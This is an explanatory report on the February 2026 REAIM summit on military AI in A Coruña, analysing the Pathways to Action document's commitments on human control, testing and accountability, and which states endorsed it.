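# The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), A Coruña, February 2026

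## What was the A Coruña summit, and how did Spain come to host it?

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, a port city in north-western Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Governments, armed forces, companies, academics and civil society groups met to discuss how militaries should develop and use artificial intelligence. The summit ended with a non-binding document called Pathways to Action. By November 2026, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of endorsing states, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 names, which did not include the United States or China.

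### What the summit was about

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it involves no weapons. In their hosting agreement, published in Spain's official gazette, the Spanish state and the city of A Coruña listed its main areas as military operations, command and control, intelligence and surveillance, training, information management and logistics (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026*, 2026).

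"Autonomous weapon" is a much narrower term. It means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

Decision-support systems fall between warehouse software and autonomous weapons. They analyse data and suggest options, such as possible targets, to a human who then decides. Israel's forces used such systems in Gaza to identify and track targets faster, according to *Artificial Urgency* (2026), a commentary on the summit from Just Security, an online forum on law and security. The commentary also cites a UN special rapporteur's finding that human oversight of Israel's AI tools was limited. Formally, such a system is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike. But if the software proposes targets faster than people can check them, the approval may mean little,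 so a discussion confined to autonomous weapons would miss much of what worries critics of military AI.

A state that endorses a REAIM document declares political support for it. Press reports often say that states "signed", but an endorsing state takes on no legal duty and breaks no treaty if it later ignores the text. The existing law of armed conflict binds it either way. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats endorsement as a barometer of how far states support limits on military AI. That seems a fair reading as long as endorsement is taken as evidence of what a government was willing to support publicly, and not of what its armed forces did afterwards.

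### The Hague, Seoul and the road to a third summit

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits in 2023. RSIS describes the series as an initiative of middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but without the military reach of the United States or China. Governments already had one formal forum on the military use of AI, a group of experts that meets in Geneva under a UN weapons convention, but it covers only autonomous weapons. REAIM covers military AI as a whole, and it includes the companies that build the systems and the academics who study them. The Spanish state and the city called the process an "incubator of ideas" in their agreement, a modest and probably accurate description, since nobody negotiates law at a REAIM summit.

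The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023 and produced the Call to Action. According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Background*, participants urged states and others to prioritise the responsible development, deployment and use of military AI. This put the subject on the agenda but largely left readers to decide what "responsible" meant.

The Seoul summit followed in September 2024 and produced the Blueprint for Action. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* explains that the blueprint's 20 actions fall into three groups: the effect of AI on international peace and security, the implementation of responsible AI, and the future governance of the field. The actions are based on the principles that military AI must comply with international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, and that humans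 remain responsible and accountable for its use and effects.

Spanish officials have described what the Seoul summit settled on human control in two ways. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS* says that the Blueprint upholds "meaningful human control". The hosting agreement refers more weakly to "appropriate" human involvement, with appropriate measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The difference is large because a state can call almost any arrangement appropriate to the circumstances, but if it claims "meaningful" control, others can at least ask whether the human could have changed the outcome.

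Between summits, the organisers held regional consultations in 2024 and 2025 to hear from governments and experts outside the founding group. Kenya hosted the African rounds in both years. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, designed and ran the 2025 series and has advised each host state. It brought the results to A Coruña in a report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, which collects national policies and covers practical matters such as how armed forces should buy AI systems and respond when one causes an incident (UNIDIR, 2026). A separate expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, published its own guidance in September 2025.

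The organisers had first planned the third summit for the second half of 2025. The reason for the delay is unclear. RSIS calls it "inadvertent" without giving a cause, and the Spanish foreign ministry does not mention it in its FAQs. RSIS thinks the delay did harm, because in the meantime states lost some of their momentum on the subject and relations between the United States and Europe worsened. It is hard to say how much a few months' delay contributed to the later shortfall in endorsements, since Washington's policy had already changed by the autumn of 2025.

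### Spain as host

Spain announced the summit on 4 December 2025, two months before it opened. The foreign and defence ministries would lead it with the city council, in coordination with the Dutch and South Korean governments, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain will host an international summit on the responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ministry for digital transformation supported it through AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

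Preparations were still under way days before the summit. On 16 December the cabinet authorised spending of up to €3 million, according to the Spanish Ministry of Finance's *Autorizados compromisos de gasto* (2025). The state and the city did not sign their agreement until 21 January, and by then the ceiling had fallen to €2 million. The agreement made the ministries responsible for the content, invitations and programme, and the city responsible for hiring the conference centre and arranging transport and catering. The draft in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026) shows that three days before the opening, the organisers still had no names for the French, Spanish, South Korean and Dutch speakers at the session on the regional consultations.

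Spain's stated aim was to move from principles to practice. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Summit 2026* that the time had come for "concrete, practical, and realistic steps". This addressed a known weakness of the Seoul text, which, according to Just Security, gave little detail on how to carry out its 20 actions. The ministry also hoped that the summit's conclusions would inform deliberations at the UN General Assembly. Two weeks after the summit, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez argued for a global framework for AI under the United Nations and said that Spain had hosted REAIM because military AI "is here to stay", as The Diplomat in Spain (2026) reported.

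A Coruña's council had said it wanted to organise the summit, and the national government backed it. The two sides wrote in their agreement that the event would bring the city an important economic benefit and raise its profile. The foreign ministry also cited the city's good infrastructure and experience with international meetings as reasons for choosing it.

Both also pointed to AESIA, which has its seat there. The agency opened in June 2024 and expected to grow to 55 staff in early 2026. Its work up to then appears to have been civilian. AESIA (2025) describes how it helped set up a scheme for testing AI systems under supervision and answered questions from the public. Its presence therefore made A Coruña a suitable place for a summit on responsible AI more than it provided expertise on weapons. The programme does not list AESIA's director general, Alberto Gago, who had been in the post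 for less than two months, among the speakers.

How the series came to Spain is less well documented. The hosting agreement covers the city's offer and the government's support for it, but not how the Dutch and South Korean governments chose a third host.

### Who came

Spain invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries. Perhaps half of those countries came, and the published counts differ, mostly because they are counts of different things:

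- RSIS gives 85 states.
- The foreign ministry, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), counted more than 80 delegations "from countries and international organisations", and more than 1,500 registered participants.
- The defence ministry's magazine, in Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), has over 1,000 people from some 85 delegations.
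- Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German technology site Heise, has 1,200 participants and 80 states.

The figures for the number of people are easy to reconcile, since not everyone who registers for a conference turns up. The figure of 85 states is less certain. If it comes from the magazine's count of 85 delegations, and some of those represented international organisations, then fewer than 85 states attended, and the share that endorsed the final document was slightly higher than in the usual comparison.

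The foreign ministry's closing release did not list the states present, but some attendees are known. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, met her counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, North Macedonia and Mauritania. Of these five states, only Kenya is listed as an endorser. China sent a delegation under Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general in its foreign ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Russia did not attend, and Just Security expected only limited engagement from the United States.

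### The two days

The organisers divided the summit into three clusters on the technology itself, its military applications, and its governance. On the first day, each plenary session introduced a theme, and participants then split into six rooms for parallel discussions.

The opening plenary covered "artificial general intelligence" (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work), AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and human control over both. The panel also recommended shortening military procurement because AI changes quickly and procurement is slow. Just Security strongly objected in a commentary, arguing that procurement takes time because this is when a military checks that a system is safe, fit for service and compliant with regulations. It argued that a ministry that cuts the process too far for fear of falling behind loses its best chance to discover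 that the product does not work. It also complained that speakers in several sessions praised "AI solutions" without saying what problem they were meant to solve.

The objection to haste is a good one. The accompanying claim, that AI has yet to deliver on inflated promises, has held up less well during 2026. But the case for careful testing doesn't depend on that claim, because a capable system that fails unpredictably is at least as dangerous in a war as a weak one.

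The first day included a two-part session on autonomous weapons. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic gave a talk on whether AI agents will end human judgement in the use of lethal force. Two defence officials disagreed most sharply over human control. Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a human must always trigger the weapon was outdated and no longer held "even for conventional weapon systems today". He wanted rules that instead assign responsibility along the whole chain of command and throughout a system's life. Spain's chief of defence staff, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, told the summit that having a "human in the loop" was a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement".

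The two positions may be closer than they sound. López Calderón explained "in the loop" by saying that individuals must always remain accountable for what an AI-enabled system does, and van der Vlugt wanted accountability too. Van der Vlugt no longer required a person to approve each attack as it happens, and the admiral's explanation doesn't clearly require this either. Van der Vlugt's rules could allow an attack that a commander answers for but that no person approved at the moment it happened. Whether the Spanish requirement would forbid such an attack depends on what "in the loop" means, which much of the diplomacy on military AI leaves undefined.

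The researcher Alice Saltini gave a talk on AI's future role in nuclear weapons, which were also discussed in a panel on whether states could agree on specific red lines. Denise Garcia of the Global Commission wanted a firm red line banning the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Another session covered confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, that rival states use to try to avoid misreading each other. Some of this work also took place outside the sessions, where UNIDIR met researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing who run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington.

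Sessions in other rooms covered more routine subjects, including predictive maintenance, logistics and staff training, which are probably closer to what most armed forces do with AI day to day. In the exhibition area, the Spanish state shipbuilder Navantia showed a digital system for running services aboard ships.

On the second day, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. Microsoft and Hitachi America were among the collaborators. The framework was apparently unfinished, since UNIDIR was still looking for partners to help develop it a week later, and Ermert described the event as a go-ahead for drafting voluntary measures.

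A storm over Galicia kept Spanish ministers from both the opening and the closing of the summit. Robles missed the opening because her plane had to land in Santiago de Compostela, and Lieutenant General Miguel Ivorra delivered the speech that the secretary of state for defence was due to give. The next day Foreign Minister José Manuel Albares, who was listed for the closing, left Madrid with the digital minister, Óscar López, but their plane turned back (The Diplomat in Spain, *Storm prevents Albares from participating in the world summit*, 2026). Alberto Ucelay, the foreign ministry's director general for foreign and security policy, closed the summit instead. He called for the conclusions to become part of the UN's open debates and for continuing dialogue between REAIM and the UN.

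## What does the outcome document ask states to do?

REAIM's published text of Pathways to Action has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven are a preamble. In paragraph 7, the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to carry out the measures in paragraphs 8 to 28. These fall into four groups: law and general practice (8–12), measures at national level (13–21), measures between states (22–24), and work with industry, academia and civil society (25–28).

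The outcome document phrases everything after paragraph 7 as an invitation to governments, companies and universities. This includes paragraph 13, even though it begins with "ensure". In practice, most of the measures only make sense for states, since universities, for example, don't have rules of engagement to revise.

Press reports described a commitment to "20 principles", including the Reuters story that Dawn published as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The outcome document doesn't use that number, and it has 21 action paragraphs. The figure of 20 may come from leaving out paragraph 28, which addresses future summit hosts, or from confusion with the 20 actions of the Seoul Blueprint.

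The preamble claims that military AI, "when appropriately applied", can protect soldiers and civilians and improve decisions. It also lists miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation as risks. Of the claimed benefits, protecting civilians is the most doubtful. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that proponents expect AI to make operations more accurate and more lawful. But *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission (GC REAIM), found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. It describes humanitarian uses, such as finding safe corridors, as more promising.

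### How firm the commitments are

The verbs differ a good deal in strength, and some paragraphs carry qualifiers that weaken them further.

| Paragraph | Subject | Main verb | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | States and people, not machines, remain responsible | Ensure | Consistent with their obligations under international law |
| 13 | Training for operators and commanders before operational use | Ensure | "Appropriate" training |
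| 16 | Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare | Conduct | Consistent with applicable obligations and national laws |
| 18 | Audit trails and incident reports | Maintain | None |
| 15 | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification | Promote, integrate | Certification "where appropriate" |
| 12 | Decision-support systems support human judgement and do not replace it | Emphasise | Human involvement "should be appropriate" |
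| 20 | Clear chains of command | Encourage | None |
| 21 | A national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer | Encourage | "Or equivalent" |
| 14 | Risk assessments before deployment | Consider | None |
| 23 | Confidence-building between states | Undertake | Voluntary, "as appropriate", partly subject to national security |

Some of the document's firmest verbs apply to duties that many states already have. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that this rule applies in peacetime as well as in war. A party to the protocol therefore takes on no new duty by endorsing paragraph 16, while a state outside the protocol can cite the word "applicable" as a reason not to change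 its practice.

Paragraph 18 is more demanding because it covers records across a system's whole life and isn't qualified by "where appropriate". But it doesn't specify what the records should contain or who may read them. GC REAIM was much more exact. Its audit trails would log the points where humans intervened, the model's settings, the training data, software patches and the system's outputs.

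Paragraph 14 uses one of the document's weakest verbs for risk assessment. States need only "consider" it, so a defence ministry that thought about an assessment and decided against one would have fully complied. The weak wording is odd because GC REAIM treats risk assessment as something militaries always do and sees no reason to exempt AI. Some accounts of the summit left out the softer wording. Revista Española de Defensa summarised the measures as "conducting" risk assessments, "ensuring" clear chains of command and "designating" a focal point, but the text uses "consider" for the first and "encourage" for the other two.

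The document's soft wording may make little difference at home for many of the endorsing states. More than half of the states on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list belong to NATO, and Admiral General López Calderón told the summit that NATO's principles for AI, including traceability, reliability and the reduction of bias, are "mandatory requirements" within the alliance. Pathways to Action is more useful to a government that is only starting to write a policy.

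The phrase "consistent with national security" appears only in paragraph 23, where it limits visits to facilities and the sharing of information about national policies and review methods. It does not limit joint seminars, table-top exercises or crisis-communication arrangements. Crisis-communication arrangements could let one military quickly tell another that a drone had crossed a border because of a fault and not on orders. They might do more than a seminar to prevent an accidental war, but the document asks states only to consider them.

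### An illustration: buying a system that recommends targets

In a hypothetical case, an army buys software that combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted phone signals. The software gives an officer a list of possible targets, each with a confidence score, and the officer approves or rejects each one. Armed forces are working on similar tools. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes Project ASGARD, a British prototype tested at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes.

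Paragraph 9 calls for responsible design from the earliest planning stage. That stage is over when the army buys a finished product, so the army would have to put its requirements into the contract and ask the supplier for evidence of how it built the software. Under paragraph 15, the army would then test the system before using it, to check that it meets its specification and works in the field. The army would also limit the system to the uses it had tested. If the tests covered armoured vehicles in open country, the army would need new tests before using the system to pick out individual fighters in a city.

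The officers who will operate the software would take part in testing and training (13). The army would consider a risk assessment (14) and guard against data poisoning, in which an enemy plants false data to mislead the system (17). A representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Centre warned the summit that poisoned data could produce false intelligence, Ermert reported.

Paragraph 16 doesn't make clear whether the software would need a legal review. It doesn't fire anything, so the army could argue that the software is neither a weapon nor a method of warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross says in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that states should also review decision-making systems that affect how they use weapons. That seems right, since a list of targets can affect an attack more than the choice of bomb does.

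Paragraph 12 is the most important one on the use of AI systems. It makes the same point as officers from Spain's army, navy and air force, who agreed at the summit that nobody should treat an AI recommendation as a binding order. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The ICRC warns that a person who launches an attack based only on the system's output is a "human rubber stamp".

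Suppose the officer has 20 seconds for each target and approves 98 out of 100. Paragraph 12 lists factors for judging how much human involvement is appropriate, including fatigue, training and risk. It sets no minimum time, requires no second source of information and doesn't limit the number of targets per hour. The army would decide all this in its own procedures and rules of engagement (19). It could decide that 20 seconds is appropriate in the circumstances, or it could design the screen to show evidence that the software is wrong about a target as well as evidence that it is right. The contrary evidence would resemble the "defeaters" that GC REAIM describes, which are signals or outside evidence that give an operator grounds to challenge the software.

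Human Rights Watch argues that existing law already restricts that last choice, because an army cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by citing time pressure it created itself. If so, paragraph 8's general reminder to comply with international law constrains the army more than the specific wording on human judgement does.

**After use.** If the software marks a delivery van as a missile launcher and the officer approves a strike that kills the driver, the army should have a record of what the system recommended and a way to report the incident (18). The state and the people involved are responsible for their actions and for omissions, such as ignoring an earlier warning (10). A clear chain of command would help investigators find out who was accountable for the approval and who had put the system into service (20). But the army need only consider the digital forensics and after-action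 reviews that such an investigation would need.

Pathways to Action leaves much else to the army's discretion. It does not ask for the army to suspend the system after a fatal error, publish the findings, let outsiders investigate or compensate the driver's family. The information-sharing in paragraph 23 concerns policies and methods, so other governments might never learn that the army owns the software. Human Rights Watch wants states to disclose how they use AI when applying force and to give victims access to remedies. It also wants them to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until such safeguards exist.

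Pathways to Action is fairly concrete about the procedures an army should have, but much vaguer about when those procedures should stop it from attacking. The example therefore only partly supports Human Rights Watch's description of the REAIM summits' outcome documents as abstract talk of "responsibility" that could obscure what the law already requires.

### Human control and nuclear weapons

The document does not ban any system or any use of AI. It mentions autonomous weapons only in paragraph 3, where the states note the work of the UN expert group on the subject. Before the outcome, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that neither earlier REAIM document contained binding rules or recommended new legal safeguards, and predicted that this one would not either.

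More surprisingly, the A Coruña text never uses the phrase "human control", although the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs stressed in its closing press release the need to preserve "human responsibility and control at all times", especially in decisions on the use of force. The Seoul Blueprint, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), came closer to the ministry's wording, referring to "human judgement and control over the use of force". The A Coruña text drops that reference but keeps the Blueprint's "appropriate" human involvement and explains what it depends on.

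The change matters most for autonomous weapons. The new wording is arguably firmer than Seoul's on decision-support systems, since it explicitly rules out replacing human judgement. But a weapon that selects its own target is not a decision-support system, so that rule doesn't obviously apply to it. Paragraph 10 still makes people accountable, much like Seoul's statement that responsibility can never pass to machines. However, the text does not rule out an attack on a target that no person approved, and neither do the rules that Jeroen van der Vlugt proposed at the summit.

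The outcome document no longer mentions nuclear weapons. In the Seoul Blueprint, states called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extended this beyond the launch order, and could cover AI that analyses warnings of an incoming attack. RSIS (2025) identified human control over nuclear weapons as one of three points in the Blueprint that could help develop norms.

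Pathways to Action does not cancel the wording it leaves out from the Seoul Blueprint. The states that endorsed it presented it as building on the Blueprint, and in paragraph 26 they undertook to promote the approaches in both earlier texts. A government can still quote the Seoul wording to another that endorsed it, although a government that dislikes the wording can now point to a newer text without it.

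### What the states took from the Global Commission

The Global Commission had asked states to do more than the outcome document does. Its chair, Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, held meetings in five regions before publishing their report. The Dutch, South Korean and Spanish foreign and defence ministries submitted comments while the commission was preparing it, so the hosts would have known what it was likely to recommend.

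In paragraph 4 of Pathways to Action, the endorsing states "take note" of the report. The commission's secretariat said the reference demonstrated the commission's "direct contribution" to policy (HCSS, 2026). In diplomatic usage, though, taking note of a report means acknowledging it without necessarily agreeing with it.

Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS compared the two documents in February 2026. They found that Pathways to Action generally reflects the commission's three guiding principles: compliance with international law, structured design and testing, and support for the people who develop and use the systems. Of its five core recommendations, they found only two. One is to anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law, and the other is to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. Three are missing:

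- a legally binding agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control
- a permanent dialogue on military AI, open to states, industry and civil society
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity

Harjani and Liu attribute the first omission to nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They add that all of those states either opposed a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. They attribute the other two omissions to resources, saying that governments are wary of new bodies they would have to sustain.

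Opposition from nuclear-armed states could explain why the outcome document doesn't call for a treaty on human control over nuclear weapons, but it explains less well why the document omits the Seoul Blueprint's non-binding sentence on the subject. The United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint with that sentence in it. GC REAIM also lists China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as having already made commitments of some kind to human control over nuclear use. The heading of the commission's recommendation asks for a "legally binding" agreement, but the commission accepts national policy declarations as one way to carry it out. Repeating the Seoul sentence at A Coruña would not have asked these five governments for much that was new, and it is unclear why the drafters left it out.

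The states borrowed more from the commission than the count of two out of five suggests. Training, audit trails, incident reporting and checks before deployment also appear in the commission's more detailed guidance. The regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts in paragraph 24 look like a decentralised version of the expert network. Paragraph 28 addresses "upcoming REAIM hosts", which implies more summits, but it creates no permanent forum. The states mostly took the commission's advice on management and left out the parts that would have bound them or set up an institution.

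### Superintelligence, hype and the time needed for testing

Paragraph 11 deals with AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system is reliable and secure. It warns that AI may advance faster than assurance methods, and gives artificial general intelligence "or even" artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as possible cases. In his foreword to the commission's report, Yun wrote that races towards both were "well underway".

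Zena Assaad, who wrote the Just Security commentary on the summit, distrusts much of the talk about fast-moving AI. She argues that no technology develops by itself, because engineers and managers make choices at every stage, and that today's models build on ideas from the 1940s. In her account, marketing obscures this work with claims of human-like intelligence. Governments then engage in what she calls "AI peacocking", showing off their adoption of AI and making others afraid of falling behind, and she cites the US defence department's January 2026 strategy as an example. She argues that this fear drives the calls for faster procurement she heard at A Coruña.

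Assaad doesn't apply this criticism to paragraph 11. She praises the outcome document as pragmatic, especially on testing and procurement. She also welcomes its echoes of the Global Commission's report, though she sat on the commission's expert advisory group and reviewed drafts of the report.

Her description of how people build AI is correct, but it doesn't make the warning in paragraph 11 hype. People can improve a technology faster than other people learn to test it, and the pace of AI progress during 2026 makes it reasonable to plan for that. Human Rights Watch says that adoption of systems already in service is outpacing testing, and that the battlefield is serving as a testing ground. The pressure on governments is also at least partly real. Dawn reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits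 but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. He thought the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use.

However, paragraph 11 supports Assaad on procurement. If assurance lags behind capability, a defence ministry needs more time to test what it buys, or should use it for fewer things. GC REAIM proposed that testing should give decision-makers as much confidence in an AI system as they have in a comparable system without AI. Pathways to Action has no equivalent standard and doesn't ask states to keep a system out of service when they cannot test it well enough.

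## Who endorsed the document, and why did the United States and China stay out?

Reuters counted 35 states that endorsed Pathways to Action on the closing day, 5 February 2026. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, gave 45 on 6 July. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 states but not when each endorsed, so it is unclear which ten joined after the closing day. The ministry's press release at the close of the summit gave no count and did not mention the United States or China.

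Reuters described the 35 endorsing countries as "around a third" of the 85 attending, but the share was 41%. Ermert reported that the text had failed to win a majority, which was true on the day. Endorsements later rose to 45, which is just over half of the attending countries if all the late endorsers had been at the summit.

### Comparison with The Hague and Seoul

Probably a little under 60 countries joined the 2023 Call to Action, though sources disagree on the total. Courthouse News, which covered the summit in The Hague, reported that 60 countries joined and 20 others attended without joining. Ynetnews (2023) put the number at over 60. Harjani says "nearly 60" and links to the Dutch government's own list, which is the best authority. His earlier commentary with Liu says "more than 50", which is compatible with that figure.

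The figure for the Seoul summit is more certain. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that 61 states supported the Blueprint for Action and more than 90 were represented at the ministerial round table. A Reuters report in Dawn, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024), reports that 96 states attended.

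| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States endorsing | About 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 by July |
| States attending | About 80 | 96 | About 85 |
| Share of those attending | About 75% | 64% | 41%, later 53% |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The share of attending governments that endorsed the document was already falling in Seoul, when the United States still supported the process. Attendance at A Coruña was only about a tenth lower than in Seoul, but endorsements fell by about a quarter, even counting those that came late. Most of the shortfall therefore came from governments that attended but did not endorse.

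### The 45 endorsers

Thirty-one of the 45 endorsing states are in Europe or on its borders, counting Türkiye, Armenia and Georgia. Canada is the only one from North America. Six are in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea), four in Africa (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three in Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and Panama).

Twenty-two of the European Union's 27 members endorsed the document. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia did not. In NATO, 24 of 32 members endorsed it, and the eight that did not were those five, the United States, Montenegro and North Macedonia. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

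No Arab state east of Morocco endorsed the document. Ynetnews named Jordan and the Palestinian Authority among the supporters of the 2023 text, but neither is on the Spanish list. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa are also missing, so the document has little support among the larger developing countries.

Endorsements fell from 61 to 45, so at least 16 states that endorsed in Seoul did not endorse at A Coruña, and more if any of the 45 are newcomers. Only eight NATO members are missing from the 2026 list, so at least eight of the states that dropped out are outside the alliance. Most of the best-known supporters endorsed again. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) named nine of the 61 Seoul endorsers, and all of them except the United States also endorsed in 2026.

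### The United States

The United States endorsed the Call to Action at the 2023 summit, where it also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration contains ten measures and calls for accountability in military AI and for a human in command of the technology. By November 2023 it had 45 supporters, not including China, according to the South China Morning Post.

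The United States could endorse the Blueprint in Seoul without departing much from its own policy. South Korean officials said the text had much in common with the American declaration, though they wanted a forum that no single country dominated. Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke at the summit.

The Biden administration then held one plenary meeting of the states supporting its declaration, in November 2024. Those states formed three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight. Harjani writes that all efforts to advance the declaration paused when the administration changed at the start of 2025. The United States had therefore stopped work on its own non-binding text about a year before it declined to endorse Spain's, so its objection was probably not just that another country had done the drafting. The South China Morning Post named ten prominent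 supporters of the American declaration, including Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and all ten endorsed Pathways to Action.

The clearest official account of the new policy concerns a United Nations vote in November 2025. The United States opposed a resolution on military AI in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security, after voting for a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The 2025 text urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and provided for a three-day exchange of views.

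The United States' *Explanation of vote* said the administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with central control over the technology and over American forces. The statement did not object to rules for military AI as such. It called the United States the "gold standard" and pointed out that the Department of War, as the administration now calls the defence department, was the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

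They also wrote that they "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". REAIM is outside the UN, has no power over anyone's armed forces, and was founded by two American allies. On a plain reading, the explanation of vote is closer to a reason for taking part in REAIM than for staying out.

The argument could perhaps be extended to A Coruña. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions, and Spain wanted the summit's conclusions to inform UN debates. A government determined to keep the UN away from AI might dislike a document intended for that use. But no American official appears to have made this argument in public, or to have given any other reason for not endorsing Pathways to Action. The rank of the American delegation is also unclear.

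Klare links the UN vote to President Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and to technology executives' claim that even mild international controls would hold back their work. This explanation fits A Coruña better, since it would apply to limits agreed anywhere. But Klare was interpreting a different decision, and a text that only asks states to "consider" risk assessments would have done little to hold back that work.

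Later reports suggest that the US Department of War was resisting limits from companies too. In March 2026 a journalist asked China's defence ministry about reports that the department had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Those reports came a month after the summit and concern the department's suppliers, not its diplomacy.

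### China

China has endorsed only one REAIM document, the 2023 Call to Action. The Reuters report from A Coruña implied that China had stayed out of both earlier texts, but Courthouse News listed it among the states that joined the Call to Action. *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, a 2024 Reuters story by Lee, also reported this correctly. China therefore changed its position between the summits in The Hague and Seoul, well before the United States did.

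China kept attending the summits. Ma Shengkun, a deputy director-general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led its delegation in Seoul, and Li Chijiang, another deputy director-general in the department, led the one in A Coruña. After the Seoul summit, a Chinese broadcaster asked the foreign ministry for details. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao listed China's principles and said other parties had "well recognized" them. She did not mention the Blueprint or explain why China had not supported it. The state-run Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had "hyped" the matter, but it gave no reason either.

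The official summary of Li's remarks at A Coruña, which Geopolitechs translated, follows the same pattern. Li called on countries to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage", keep relevant weapon systems under human control and support the UN's role. The summary gives no reason why China did not endorse the document.

China's published positions overlap considerably with Pathways to Action. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' paper for the UN Secretary-General, calls for compliance with humanitarian law, risk assessment, training, and testing according to a system's level of risk. It also says humans should remain "the final subject of responsibility". Its wording on control of weapons is stronger than the summit's, which leaves out "human control", but it covers only "relevant" weapon systems,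 and the government does not say which ones those are.

Two Chinese demands have no close match in what Pathways to Action asks states to do. China wants major powers to refrain from using AI to seek absolute military advantage, a demand aimed fairly obviously at the United States. It also wants governance frameworks to rest on broad participation and "extensive consensus", with the UN playing "its due role". China has been less hostile than the United States at the UN. It was not among the five states that voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated the call for human control at the UN's exchanges in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

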